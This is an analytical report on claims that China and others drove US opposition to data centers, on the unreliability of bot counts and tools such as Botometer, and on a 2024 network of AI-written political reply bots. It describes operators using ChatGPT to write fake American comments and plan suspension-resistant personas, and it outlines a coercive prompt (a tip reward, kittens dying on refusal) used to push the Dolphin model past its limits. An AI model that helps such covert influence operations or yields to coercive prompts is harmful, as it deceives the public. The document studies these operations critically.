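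On 25 June, Kevin O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that China or the CCP funded either group or three people he named, according to Fortune (2026). He told FOX 13 News that before the post he had received a letter demanding that he clarify his position. KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News* reports that the Fox host Maria Bartiromo apologised on air the day after the post. In July the two groups and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation in federal court. Fox says it corrected the record on every program where he had made the claims and will fight the lawsuit.

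By then O'Leary had agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size, after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

### OpenAI's two campaigns

On 10 June, OpenAI published the first direct evidence of a covert Chinese campaign in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it thought had probably originated in China. It named their activities "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs".

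The people behind Data Center Bandwagon asked ChatGPT, in Simplified Chinese, for English comments that appeared to come from Americans. They used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. They also requested comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in future years. The comics blamed AI for rising prices and showed ordinary households paying them. Accounts on X posted this material with links to genuine news stories. The operators also used ChatGPT to write code for automatic logins and tried to use it to insult Chinese dissidents.

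OpenAI could also read work reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to polish. One described a Facebook plan that included believable everyday personas, advertising and backup accounts in case the first ones were removed. OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It did not name the company or say which client, if any, had ordered the posts about data centers.

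Some press reports, including SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, said that OpenAI had placed this campaign in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. SlashGear's headline was also close to the opposite of what OpenAI had found. OpenAI gave that rating to Tech and Tariffs, a campaign that criticised American trade policy. It did not rate Data Center Bandwagon, and wrote only that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity.

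The mistake makes little difference overall, but the rating may not apply to Data Center Bandwagon. Category One is for material that stays on a single platform, and OpenAI says the campaign's operators posted their output on several. If the posts about data centers were among the material on other platforms, the campaign could belong in Category Two even if it persuaded nobody.

Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale and now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the debate had existed before the operation tried to interfere in it. He saw no sign that the operation had succeeded. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, had followed opposition to data centers for a year and told WIRED that Americans were leading the online conversation. It had found no organised foreign campaign, with two possible exceptions: a network with AI-generated avatars that sporadically mentioned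 American technology companies, and some Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money.

### Alethea's count of foreign coverage

On 9 July Alethea, a company that monitors online threats for its clients, published a broader analysis, *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026). It covers openly published state media, covert operations and mass-produced AI content. It counts about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media from January to June, or about four a day.

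Four articles a day is the combined total for three countries' state media, on a subject that was constantly in the news. About 46 Chinese articles, fewer than two a week, contrasted China's successes with American failures. These counts don't measure how many Americans read the articles. To show that this much coverage was unusual, Alethea would need a comparison, such as how often the same outlets wrote about American housing or how often British newspapers wrote about data centers.

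Alethea did find fabricated content. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, used a fake version of the news site TechCrunch to warn of an earthquake at a data center site in Armenia. The case is good evidence of what Russian operators are willing to do, but given its location, it does little to show that they shaped a zoning dispute in Virginia.

The Facebook pages run from Bangladesh seem to have the largest known audiences of the fake or anonymous accounts in this dispute. Axios found that one of them, "Indiana Life", had 44,000 followers. 404 Media found hundreds of similar pages, with names such as "Life in Texas", and treated them as spam that follows whatever Americans are worried about. Nobody has shown that a government runs these pages.

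The *New York Times* covered Alethea's analysis under the headline "China, Russia and Others Seek to Inflame Debate Over A.I. Data Centers". "Seek to" is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take the headline to mean that they had succeeded. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, found no factual errors in the analysis but objected that it grouped a few fabrications with a lot of accurate journalism. Nearly all the examples were translations, reposts or rewrites of work by American reporters and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea did not dispute this, and told Richards that foreign actors often don't need to invent anything.

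Richards is right that a foreign newspaper deceives no one by repeating a true Reuters story. But someone who poses as an American to share the same story deceives readers about who is posting it, and Data Center Bandwagon's accounts did this while linking to genuine news. Whether a post is accurate and whether the account behind it is genuine therefore need to be checked separately.

Alethea also told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". Yet the company had described data centers as the first industry in which the foreign "playbook" had "fully played out", and warned that unchecked activity could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects. In its analysis, the company calls the opposition real and homegrown rather than created by foreign states.

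### One account in a thousand

On 27 August, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It said 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". The posts said that data centers raised electricity prices and strained the grid.

Of the 200,000 accounts, 200, or 0.1%, posted about data centers. X has not said what the other 199,800 posted about, if anything.

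Headlines often left out the proportion. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, gives the figure of 200 in her first sentence and later calls the opposition "very real", but the headline mentions neither. The full headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* adds that the farm posted "to thousands of followers", although TechRadar itself noted that X had published no figures for reach. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), presents as fact what X had described only as a possibility ("could manipulate").

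A small proportion does not by itself make a campaign harmless, since 200 accounts with large followings could reach many people. To find out whether they did, somebody had to find the accounts and see who had responded to them.

### How Linvill checked X's claim

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, tried to do this within a day. X had published screenshots of some posts but no list of accounts. TNW describes his method, based on what he told Business Insider.

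Linvill first chose a search term from the screenshots, the hashtag "capacityauction". Few ordinary users would write about capacity auctions, so most posts with that hashtag would probably belong to the campaign. A search for "datacenters" would have returned posts from thousands of real people.

He then searched a Clemson archive that keeps data from accounts X has suspended, because their posts are no longer visible on X. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. According to Linvill's spreadsheet, each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

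He also found that at least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement on their posts. He called the episode a "non-story" and said that no real humans had seen the posts about data centers.

Linvill also recognised some of the posts in X's screenshots as ones from OpenAI's June report, which lists the same hashtag. The two companies had therefore found at least partly the same campaign, and the June and August disclosures probably describe one Chinese operation rather than two. The August disclosure came seven months after the posts that Linvill found, so it was not evidence of a new surge.

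His check covered only 59 of the 200 accounts, about 30%, and he found them through one hashtag, although the campaign used others. If the 59 accounts posted two or three times each, they would have produced 118 to 177 posts. He found 90, so some of their posts probably lacked the hashtag. A few people may also have read a post without liking or replying to it, so "no real humans" is a little too strong.

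The archive could also have skewed the result, because it holds accounts that X had suspended. An account that X caught after three posts had no time to build a following. Accounts that X missed would not be in the archive, and they would have had longer to find an audience. X could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the number of views for each of the 200 accounts. Until it does, Linvill's result is the best available evidence, and it suggests that the accounts had almost no audience.

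### What polls can rule out

Opposition to data centers did rise quickly. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, compares two polls by the climate news outlet Heatmap. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, cites a Gallup poll, and Walker reports surveys by the University of Pennsylvania and YouGov.

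| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Voters evenly split on a data center near them |
| University of Pennsylvania | February and March 2026 | 49% opposed to new data centers in their area |
| Gallup | Spring 2026 | 71% opposed to one where they live |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% opposed, 21% in favor |
| University of Pennsylvania | Early August 2026 | 61% opposed to new data centers in their area |
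| YouGov | August 2026 | 47% call new data centers bad for the country, 24% good |

In the Gallup poll, 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed data centers. Only 53% of all respondents said they would oppose a nuclear power plant near their home.

These results rule out the idea that bots merely made a small opposition look large. A few hundred fake accounts can make a hashtag trend, but they cannot inflate the opposition measured in several surveys by different pollsters. But the polls cannot show why people hold their opinions. Someone who learned about electricity prices from a Chinese comic strip would give the same answer as someone who learned about them from an electricity bill.

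The size of the change makes it very unlikely that Chinese accounts on X played a large role. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the 12-point rise in the University of Pennsylvania's surveys between March and August represents about 32 million people. The 90 posts that Linvill found appeared in January, before the first survey, and most or all of them got no response. It is hard to see how they could have changed the opinions of millions of people.

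Americans could also have turned against data centers without foreign influence. Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and support there for building more fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026, according to a poll that the Bitcoin Policy Institute itself cites. Many Virginians would have heard about data centers from neighbours and local news. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data center construction there in August. He said that China was trying to influence the debate, but that he had acted because of what Texans told him.

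National polls are less useful for judging a single county's decision. A few dozen organised people can fill a council meeting, and no survey would show whether someone abroad had paid for their buses and leaflets.

### Effort and impact

Renée DiResta used to study influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which examined accounts that platforms had removed. She argues in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

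Her main example comes from October 2022, when Twitter (now X) gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted that year's American midterm elections. Twitter had linked three to China and three to Iran. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. The most successful tweet received 31,303 engagements, so such networks do occasionally find an audience. Likes can also come from other accounts in the same network, so even the remaining 16% may not all have reached real people.

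Outsiders could work this out because Twitter had shared the data. X did not publish similar data in August 2026, and Linvill had to start from a hashtag in a picture. DiResta also asks whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign against data centers or one theme of a much larger spam operation. If the operators post about everything, a few posts about data centers are weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

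DiResta thinks failed operations like the one on X are still worth disrupting, because a network that nobody removes can build up legitimacy. An account that posts harmless local news for two years will look far more trustworthy when it turns to politics than one created last week. Removing an account does little harm as long as it really is fake.

### What sceptics could be missing

The posts on X may have failed because X suspended the accounts early. If so, their tiny audience is partly a result of X's enforcement and does not show that the same operators could never find readers. OpenAI described a plan for Facebook that was designed to avoid early suspension by using patient, believable personas. The company did not report how far the operators had got with this plan, and a search of suspended X accounts could not detect activity on Facebook.

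Secret payments are even harder to find, because researchers who study posts would not normally see bank transfers. Investigators with the power to demand financial records might. The lack of public evidence is therefore a weaker reason to doubt secret payments than to doubt bots. Linvill told NPR in June that he could not rule out that China was secretly paying influencers or others, though he saw no need for China to do so.

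The Justice Department may already be investigating Singham's funding. A letter to the department from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) cites Fox News reports from June that a grand jury investigation had begun. Grand juries hear evidence in secret, so the public does not know what this one has found.

The strongest claim about impact concerns Singham's network, not the bots. Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, told a House subcommittee on 15 September that the network's activities had affected 21 campaigns in 14 states. He said they had contributed to ten moratoriums, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects, and to delays or reductions involving $23.6 billion in proposed investment, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026).

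Even if all of this is correct, it covers a small part of the opposition. TNW had reported more than 500 moratoriums by August, and ten would be about 2% of that total. Ten would be 19% of the 54 local moratoriums counted in the institute's May report, but that count was earlier and may have used a narrower definition. "Contributed to" can mean anything from leading a campaign to attending a meeting that was already full of residents. Measuring the network's effect would require comparing those 21 places with similar ones where it was absent.

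Lyman himself warned against treating every opponent as part of a foreign campaign. "Two things can be true at once," he said, meaning that the influence campaign exists and that Americans have genuine concerns.

### Who gains from the claim

Most of the people who published evidence of Chinese influence would benefit if the public believed it. OpenAI needs data centers to run its models. Elon Musk, who owns X, also has AI companies that depend on data centers. O'Leary was trying to build one. Alethea sells protection against the sort of threat it described. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a big technology company with a "vested interest".

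OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate the campaign, so its finding that the campaign had almost no effect is more believable. X left out the figures that would have shown whether its discovery mattered. Its claim that the accounts were Chinese is still plausible, because OpenAI reached the same conclusion from its own records of the same campaign.

The sceptics have interests too. Activists want people to see their movement as local, and Greenpeace, whose research director called the accusations "lazy and insulting", has received money from one of the foundations in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report. DiResta is defending the field she built her career in. Masley's view is harder for those who blame China to dismiss. He describes himself as favoring markets and economic growth, and has little sympathy with the anti-building politics that he thinks drives the backlash, yet he considers China's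 effect on it negligible.

### Requests for an official answer

Republicans in Congress asked the government several times to investigate. In early June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee requested a briefing from the FBI and White House advisers. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. The estimate measures the opposition's effect, regardless of who was behind it. On the day OpenAI published its report, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate.

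On 23 September, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, had written to ask that the tax authorities investigate nonprofits they accused of helping a Chinese influence campaign. Such letters are requests for evidence, and Lyman, who had testified the week before, had made the original allegation.

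As of early December 2026, no American agency appears to have published a finding that China funded the opposition to data centers or measurably affected it. The FBI may have briefed the committee in private.

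## Taylor Swift, Chappell Roan and the trouble with counting bots

Darren Linvill used X's screenshots to trace some of the suspected Chinese accounts and found that most had drawn no response. Companies that monitor social media for paying clients often publish little more than a percentage, which outsiders cannot check in the same way. Two widely repeated percentages came from GUDEA, a startup founded in 2023.

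### The accusations against two singers

Taylor Swift released her album *The Life of a Showgirl* on 3 October 2025. Much of the argument about it concerned its lyrics and quality, but some people accused her of secretly supporting Donald Trump or of using Nazi symbols. They thought the lightning-bolt charms on a necklace she sold looked like SS insignia. In December, GUDEA concluded that a small group of apparently coordinated accounts had pushed the most inflammatory claims, according to Rolling Stone India's *Taylor Swift’s Last Album Sparked Bizarre Accusations of Nazism*.

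In March 2026, the footballer Jorginho Frello complained that a security guard had made his stepdaughter cry after she walked past Chappell Roan's table at a hotel breakfast. Roan said the guard was not part of her team, and the guard confirmed this. GUDEA then studied three days of posts about the incident. *Chappell Roan Backlash Over Security Guard Incident Fueled by Bot-Driven Smear Campaign* (Kaye, 2026) reported that likely bots had written more than 23% of them.

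GUDEA supplied the totals and percentages in this table. The other numbers follow from them if GUDEA used "conversation volume" to mean the number of posts.

| | Taylor Swift | Chappell Roan |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 4 to 18 October 2025 | 20 to 22 March 2026 |
| Platforms | 14 | 7 |
| Posts | 24,679 | 100,030 |
| Accounts | 18,213 | 54,334 |
| "Non-typical" accounts | 3.77%, or about 687 | 4.2%, or about 2,282 |
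| Posts by those accounts | 28%, or about 6,900 | 23%, or about 23,000 |
| Posts per "non-typical" account | 10 | 10 |
| Posts per other account | 1.01 | 1.5 |

Niemietz, in the New York Daily News, gave the Swift period as 8 to 14 October. Rolling Stone's longer period is more likely to be right, because one of the two peaks GUDEA described fell on 6 and 7 October.

### Ten posts each

The 687 accounts in the Swift data averaged ten posts in 15 days. Someone who loves or hates Swift could write that many during an album release without any software. The accounts in the Roan data posted more often, a little over three times a day, but an angry person could also do that by hand.

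A few very active accounts can skew an average. If ten of the 687 accounts had posted 300 times each, the rest would have averaged fewer than six posts. GUDEA did not publish the distribution of posts per account.

The figure for the other accounts in the Swift data is stranger. About 17,500 accounts wrote about 17,800 posts. Each account must have written at least one post to be in the data, so at most a few hundred can have posted more than once. It is hard to believe that so few ordinary people posted about Taylor Swift twice in two weeks.

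GUDEA may have classed most people who posted repeatedly as non-typical, so the category would include many keen fans and critics. Or it may have collected only a small sample of the posts, so that someone who wrote five usually appears once. A sample seems likely, since 24,679 posts is very few for a very popular album on 14 platforms. But if GUDEA collected one post in 20, the non-typical accounts would have written about 200 posts each, or 13 a day, and would look less like casual fans. The figure of ten posts each is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that these accounts were casual fans.

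### What GUDEA meant by "inauthentic"

GUDEA defined inauthentic accounts as those that "operate in ways that distort the online conversation", for instance by posting in automated patterns, repeating identical messages at scale or coordinating with networks of other accounts. The definition appears in Digitpatrox's *A vague study on Nazi bots created chaos*, a repost of an article from The Verge. It does not depend on how much an account posts, so a fan who wrote ten different complaints about the album would not meet it. It might, however, include real people in a fan club who agreed to post the same slogan.

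It is also unclear whether every non-typical account was inauthentic in this sense. According to The Needle Drop's *Horrible Taylor Swift Propaganda*, a scathing critique by the music reviewer Anthony Fantano, GUDEA sorted users into typical users, influencers, outliers, facilitators and power players without explaining how it told them apart. If everyone outside the typical group counted as non-typical, the 3.77% could include popular commentators posting under their own names.

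GUDEA used the fairly careful phrase "suggesting coordinated influence" about the 3.77%, but journalists were less careful. The Jewish Chronicle explained "inauthentic users" as "i.e. bots", and the subheading of The Independent's *Taylor Swift’s album sparked accusations of Nazism* attributed the accusations as a whole to "bot-like accounts". In the Roan case, Her Campus quotes a BuzzFeed article that explained "non-typical" as "very likely to be bots". IBTimes UK's *Is Chappell Roan Victim To 'Bot-Driven Online Attack'?* says only that people widely interpret the term that way, but it also reproduces a post from the entertainment account Pop Crave that attributes the words "very likely" to GUDEA itself.

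GUDEA found that most users behaved typically and that much of the discussion was free of outside influence, but many readers took the Swift story to mean that bots had produced the backlash. GUDEA considered several kinds of criticism authentic, including complaints about cultural appropriation and Swift's use of African American Vernacular English, and general criticism of the album and her wealth. The accounts it considered suspicious amplified three other topics: the supposed Nazi symbols, her supposed support for Trump, and the politics of her relationship with the football player Travis Kelce.

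Some critics of the album, including Black women who had objected to its lyrics, felt that Rolling Stone had called them bots. The story's headline had called the accusations against Swift "a Coordinated Attack", but Miles Klee, who wrote the story, told The Verge that many people had made even the extreme accusations in earnest.

### What the company published about its method

GUDEA told The Verge that it collects posts about an entity, such as Swift or her album, from hundreds of sources instead of searching for keywords. Deep learning models then look for patterns, and generative AI helps only with the final interpretation. According to IBTimes UK's *Taylor Swift Smear Campaign Probe*, GUDEA also told a French journalist that its techniques include mapping networks, tracing how messages spread and looking for accounts created at about the same time.

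These techniques are reasonable, but nobody could repeat the work from a list of them. Jessica Maddox, who studies social media at the University of Georgia, pointed out that GUDEA had published no detailed methodology, breakdown by platform or example posts, and little about how it chose the sample or what statistical tests it ran.

Maddox, who says she is a fan of Swift, still thought the episode looked inauthentic. The accusations arrived suddenly, faded quickly and used much the same phrases on every platform. But fans also react suddenly to news. GUDEA's second peak, on 13 and 14 October, came after Swift put the necklace on sale. Suspected accounts wrote about 40% of the posts on those two days, and people who had just seen a new product wrote the rest.

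GUDEA also reported "a significant user overlap" between the accounts that called Swift a Nazi and those in a separate campaign against the actress Blake Lively. This could be good evidence of a network for hire, or it could mean that people who follow one celebrity scandal tend to follow others. A comparison with the overlap among ordinary users would help to distinguish the two explanations, but neither Rolling Stone nor The Verge gives one.

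Some of Swift's critics suspected that she had paid for the study. GUDEA and Klee both denied it, and no evidence contradicts them. But GUDEA stands to gain from the impression that bots are attacking famous people, since MediaPost reports that it works on reputation management for large companies and public relations firms. It gave Rolling Stone the story as an exclusive. After finishing the study, it also contacted lawyers it believed represented Swift, and says it heard nothing back.

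Several kinds of evidence would help to separate fans from bots:

- Each account's history. A fan will often have posted about Swift for years, while a hired account may have switched to her from cryptocurrency or football.
- The timing of its posts. People sleep, and they take a while to type.
- A comparison with a quieter album release, to show how many ordinary fans post ten times.
- Login records, which only the platforms have and which can show whether one operator controls many accounts.

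Publishing the 687 account names, or giving them to an independent researcher in confidence, would let outsiders check most of this. Methods for detecting coordination also work better on groups of accounts than on single accounts.

### How a bot score works

Academic researchers have published much more than GUDEA has about how they find bots, so the weaknesses of their methods are easier to see. The best-known tool is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University developed for Twitter. It gives each account a bot score, which measures how closely the account resembles known bots.

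Botometer's developers started with labelled examples, and by 2019 they had 57,155 accounts labelled "bot" and 30,853 labelled "human". For each account, early versions of the tool calculated more than 1,000 features, such as the account's age, how often it tweeted, how many followers its contacts had and what kinds of words it used. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, then learned which combinations of features were typical of each label.

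Botometer's classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an account's features, then classifies the account as "bot" or "human". The bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot, so 60 trees out of 100 give a score of 0.6. To count bots, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, often 0.5, and treat every account above it as a bot.

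*Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter by several of Botometer's developers, reports that users very commonly misread a score of, say, 0.6 as a 60% chance that the account was a bot. The developers later switched to a scale from zero to five so that the score would look less like a percentage.

The score also cannot be more accurate than the labels on the training examples. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) traces the largest group of "bots" in those examples to spam and advertising accounts from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who first collected those accounts called them "content polluters" and had not claimed they were automated. Other labels came from volunteers who may have treated a missing profile picture or digits in a username as a sign of a bot.

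### The base-rate problem

Even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag real people if bots are rare. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a test catches 90% of bots but wrongly flags 10% of people. It will flag 450 of the 500 bots and 950 of the 9,500 people, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts will belong to real people.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of bots before anyone runs the test. The same test gives these results for 10,000 accounts:

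| True share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 995 | 4% |

A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot in the 5% case would report that 14% of the accounts were bots, almost three times the true share. If there were no bots, the researcher would still report 10%.

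Researchers who know a test's error rates can correct the count. They subtract the false positive rate from the share of accounts flagged, then divide by the difference between the share of bots caught and the false positive rate. Here that gives (14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%), or 5%, the correct share of bots. But if the test wrongly flags 13% of humans instead of 10%, the same 14% would imply a true share of only about 1.3%. The correction needs precise error rates for the people in the study, and fans in the middle of an argument may be wrongly flagged far more often than the accounts in a test set.

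GUDEA classed only 3.77% of accounts as non-typical, so modest errors could explain the whole figure. If its method wrongly flagged one real person in 26, it would have flagged about 700 of the 18,213 accounts even if none were bots. The real error rate may be much lower, but Maddox's account of what GUDEA left out gives no reason to think GUDEA published one.

### Tests of Botometer

Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018, at the usual cut-off, it classified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later it flagged only 0.4% of them. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had meanwhile added the politicians to the labelled examples, which would improve the results for Congress but not for anyone else. In May 2019 Botometer still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff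 of the German news agency dpa. It also missed many real bots, including 60.7% of those in Botwiki, a public collection.

These groups are not typical of Twitter, because journalists and politicians post a lot, often on a schedule and sometimes with help from staff. To test Botometer on ordinary users, Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a peer-reviewed study by Keller and Klinger, which had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties during the 2017 election campaign were social bots.

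With the same cut-off of 3.8 out of 5, Gallwitz and Kreil counted 270,572 of 521,991 accounts (51.8%) as bots in May 2019. With the more common cut-off of 2.5, the share would have been 67%. They could think of no reason why bots should have multiplied fivefold since the election, so the increase probably came from the tool.

They then sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109 to inspect. They read the accounts' tweets, looked for odd timing and checked which apps had sent the posts. They did the same with flagged accounts from other research, several hundred in all, and found no social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. They did find a few partly automated accounts, such as ones that copied posts from another platform.

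A search of 109 accounts can miss rare bots. By a standard statistical rule, finding none means that bots probably made up less than about 3% of the accounts Botometer flagged. Botometer would then have correctly flagged at most about 1.4% of the parties' followers as bots, compared with the 51.8% it flagged in total. Gallwitz and Kreil might also have mistaken a very convincing bot for a person, and Twitter would already have suspended the clumsiest ones. But the possibility that some bots were too convincing to recognise is not enough to justify flagging half of the parties' followers.

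Gallwitz and Kreil also make a logical objection to using bot scores to estimate how common bots are. The estimate depends on the cut-off, and the more bots someone expects, the lower the cut-off they will choose and the more bots they will find. Botometer offers a score adjusted for how common bots are, but the adjustment assumes that 15% of accounts are bots. That figure came from a study that used an earlier version of Botometer, and nobody had verified its results by hand.

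### The developers' defence

Botometer's developers agree with much of this. Yang and colleagues write that the tool becomes less accurate for accounts unlike those it was trained on, such as new kinds of bots or accounts in other languages, which would include the German followers. When they trained classifiers on one collection of accounts and tested them on another, accuracy often fell sharply.

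They also defend the tool's record. Early versions of Botometer scored 90 to 94% on a common measure of accuracy. This means that, given a random bot and a random person from the labelled data, those versions gave the bot the higher score at least nine times out of ten. That is a real achievement, but it was measured on labelled data, and ranking two accounts correctly is easier than working out how many of a million accounts are bots.

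Yang and colleagues still consider bots prevalent, and cite an estimate that 9 to 15% of active Twitter accounts were automated in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil consider this estimate circular. Gallwitz and Kreil are more convincing on this point because they looked at the flagged accounts and listed examples that others could check, while the researchers behind the German study could not give them one credible example of a social bot. A high score may still help in choosing which accounts a person should examine.

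### Less data and better-written bots

Gallwitz and Kreil could repeat the German study only because Twitter let researchers download account data for free. Twitter ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and many research projects stopped. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data. Yang and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that the law might help, but that nobody knew how well it would work. Facebook had never shared much data about individual accounts. Outsiders now find it harder to check a company's bot percentage on X, even if the company describes its method in full.

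Language models have made repeated text, one of the most useful clues to a coordinated campaign, less reliable. Operators used to have many accounts post the same message, which anyone could find with a search. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts on X that used language models to reword messages supporting figures and policies of the second Trump administration, so each post differed slightly from the others. Investigators can still compare meaning and timing, but real supporters of a policy also make similar points at similar times.

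AI-written text does not prove that an account is fake, either, because many people use chatbots to tidy up their posts. A classifier trained on spam from 2009 is unlikely to handle either change well.

### Bots usually join late

Graphika, which also followed the data center debate, argues that counting bots is often the wrong way to understand a backlash. In *(Don’t) Blame it on the Bots* (2025), the company writes that outrage against a brand often starts with influential people whose followers trust them, and that other influencers and news outlets then pick it up. Bots tend to join an argument already under way and can make it look larger, but they seldom have the trust needed to lead it.

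Graphika, for example, cites research on communities that discuss vaccines. The researchers measured what people saw instead of how much bots posted, and found that the vast majority engaged with posts by humans and never with the bots' posts criticising vaccines.

Fans can easily be miscounted as bots. Graphika notes that K-pop fans posted more than 6 billion tweets in 2019, in bursts that looked automated. They also coordinated openly, and once got Twitter to restore a singer's account it had removed. A method that treats high volume and repetition as suspicious will flag these fans first.

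Graphika sells analysis of online communities, so an argument against relying on bot counts suits its business. Its general claim also rests mostly on its own casework, but the claim fits the Roan episode well. Frello published the original complaint under his own name, and a famous footballer's story about a crying child would have spread without bots. Some of the heaviest posters may have wanted money, since X pays certain users for the engagement their posts attract. Spitfire News blames that incentive for part of the backlash.

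In GUDEA's account of the Swift accusations, the order is reversed, with inauthentic accounts planting the Nazi claim on fringe sites such as 4chan before real people took it up elsewhere. Dated posts could show whether the claim appeared there first. They could not easily show that a coordinated group planted it, because most people on 4chan post without a username, and users who like to provoke could call Swift a Nazi without coordinating.

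Even by GUDEA's account, real users mostly joined in to criticise the claim or to compare Swift with the rapper Kanye West. GUDEA wrote that the episode reshaped "public perception even when most users do not believe the originating claim". But it counted posts, which cannot show that anyone's opinion of Swift changed.

### One reply in four in Georgia

Similar percentages now appear in election coverage. The day before the November 2026 vote, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported on an analysis of the Georgia governor's race by Cyabra, a company that looks for online manipulation. Cyabra said that in some periods, including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classified as inauthentic.

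"As many as" means that one in four was the peak share of replies, so the average for the campaign was lower. The share of accounts could be much smaller if they behaved like those in GUDEA's Swift data, where under 4% of accounts made 28% of the posts. People who often argue about politics also write far more replies than most, so a test that mistakes a few of them for bots will greatly inflate the total.

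Cyabra added that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another in the same conversations. Such timing is stronger evidence of coordination in a quiet thread than in a busy one. If a thread gets 3,600 replies an hour during a debate, it averages one every second, so nearly everyone in it posts within seconds of somebody else.

WSB-TV's story does not establish that AI wrote the replies. Rajiv Garg, a professor at Emory University, told the station that AI lets operators run such accounts "for pennies", but this only explains how someone could have done it. Cyabra did not find out who ran the accounts, whether they were in the United States or why they attacked both candidates. Garg suggested that the aim may have been division, but one would also expect attacks on both candidates if Cyabra had misclassified a mixture of real Democrats and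 Republicans as fake.

The story doesn't say how many people saw the replies. Many replies to a popular post sit far down the page, where few readers go, so a quarter of the replies could be a much smaller share of what people read. A poll before the vote had the candidates 0.03 percentage points apart, so almost anything might have affected the result. But the posts attacked both candidates, and nobody has shown which of them, if either, lost votes because of them.

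Cyabra has produced higher figures. In 2024 it attributed 40% of the activity on two of Musk's posts against Kamala Harris's presidential ticket to inauthentic accounts, according to GZERO Media's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets*. The two percentages don't show that the problem had shrunk by 2026, because the earlier one covers activity on two posts by the platform's owner and the later one covers replies about a state election in its busiest weeks.

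## Two real bot networks: one identified, one blamed on the wrong people

Cyabra's estimate for Georgia depends on a classifier that outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers have better evidence about two bot networks from 2024, because some of the accounts posted text that only a badly supervised language model is likely to produce. Nobody has established who ran either network, though in the Canadian case rival politicians blamed the Conservative Party.

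### 686 accounts that only replied

Darren Linvill, who later checked X's claim about data centers, and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren studied a network of at least 686 accounts that replied to posts about American politics. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes accounts with ordinary-sounding names that often used pictures of families, soldiers, Christian symbols or Donald Trump. Between January and September 2024, the accounts wrote more than 130,000 posts, all of them replies. They did not respond when somebody answered.

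Linvill and Warren do not explain how they found the accounts or decided which belonged to the network. But unlike GUDEA, they published examples of the posts, and some contain strong evidence that AI wrote them. In May, one account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI" and offered to help him. In June, the network switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions on what it will write. Dolphin often added notes about its instructions. One reply calling for a border wall ended with a note that it did not mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions".

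Other replies mentioned saving kittens and earning a $2,000 tip. The operator had evidently copied a prompt published by Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford. It tells the model that it and its mother will receive $2,000 whenever it obeys, and that a kitten will die whenever it refuses. These leaks are weak evidence about the posts without them, but the accounts behaved so similarly that AI probably wrote most of those too.

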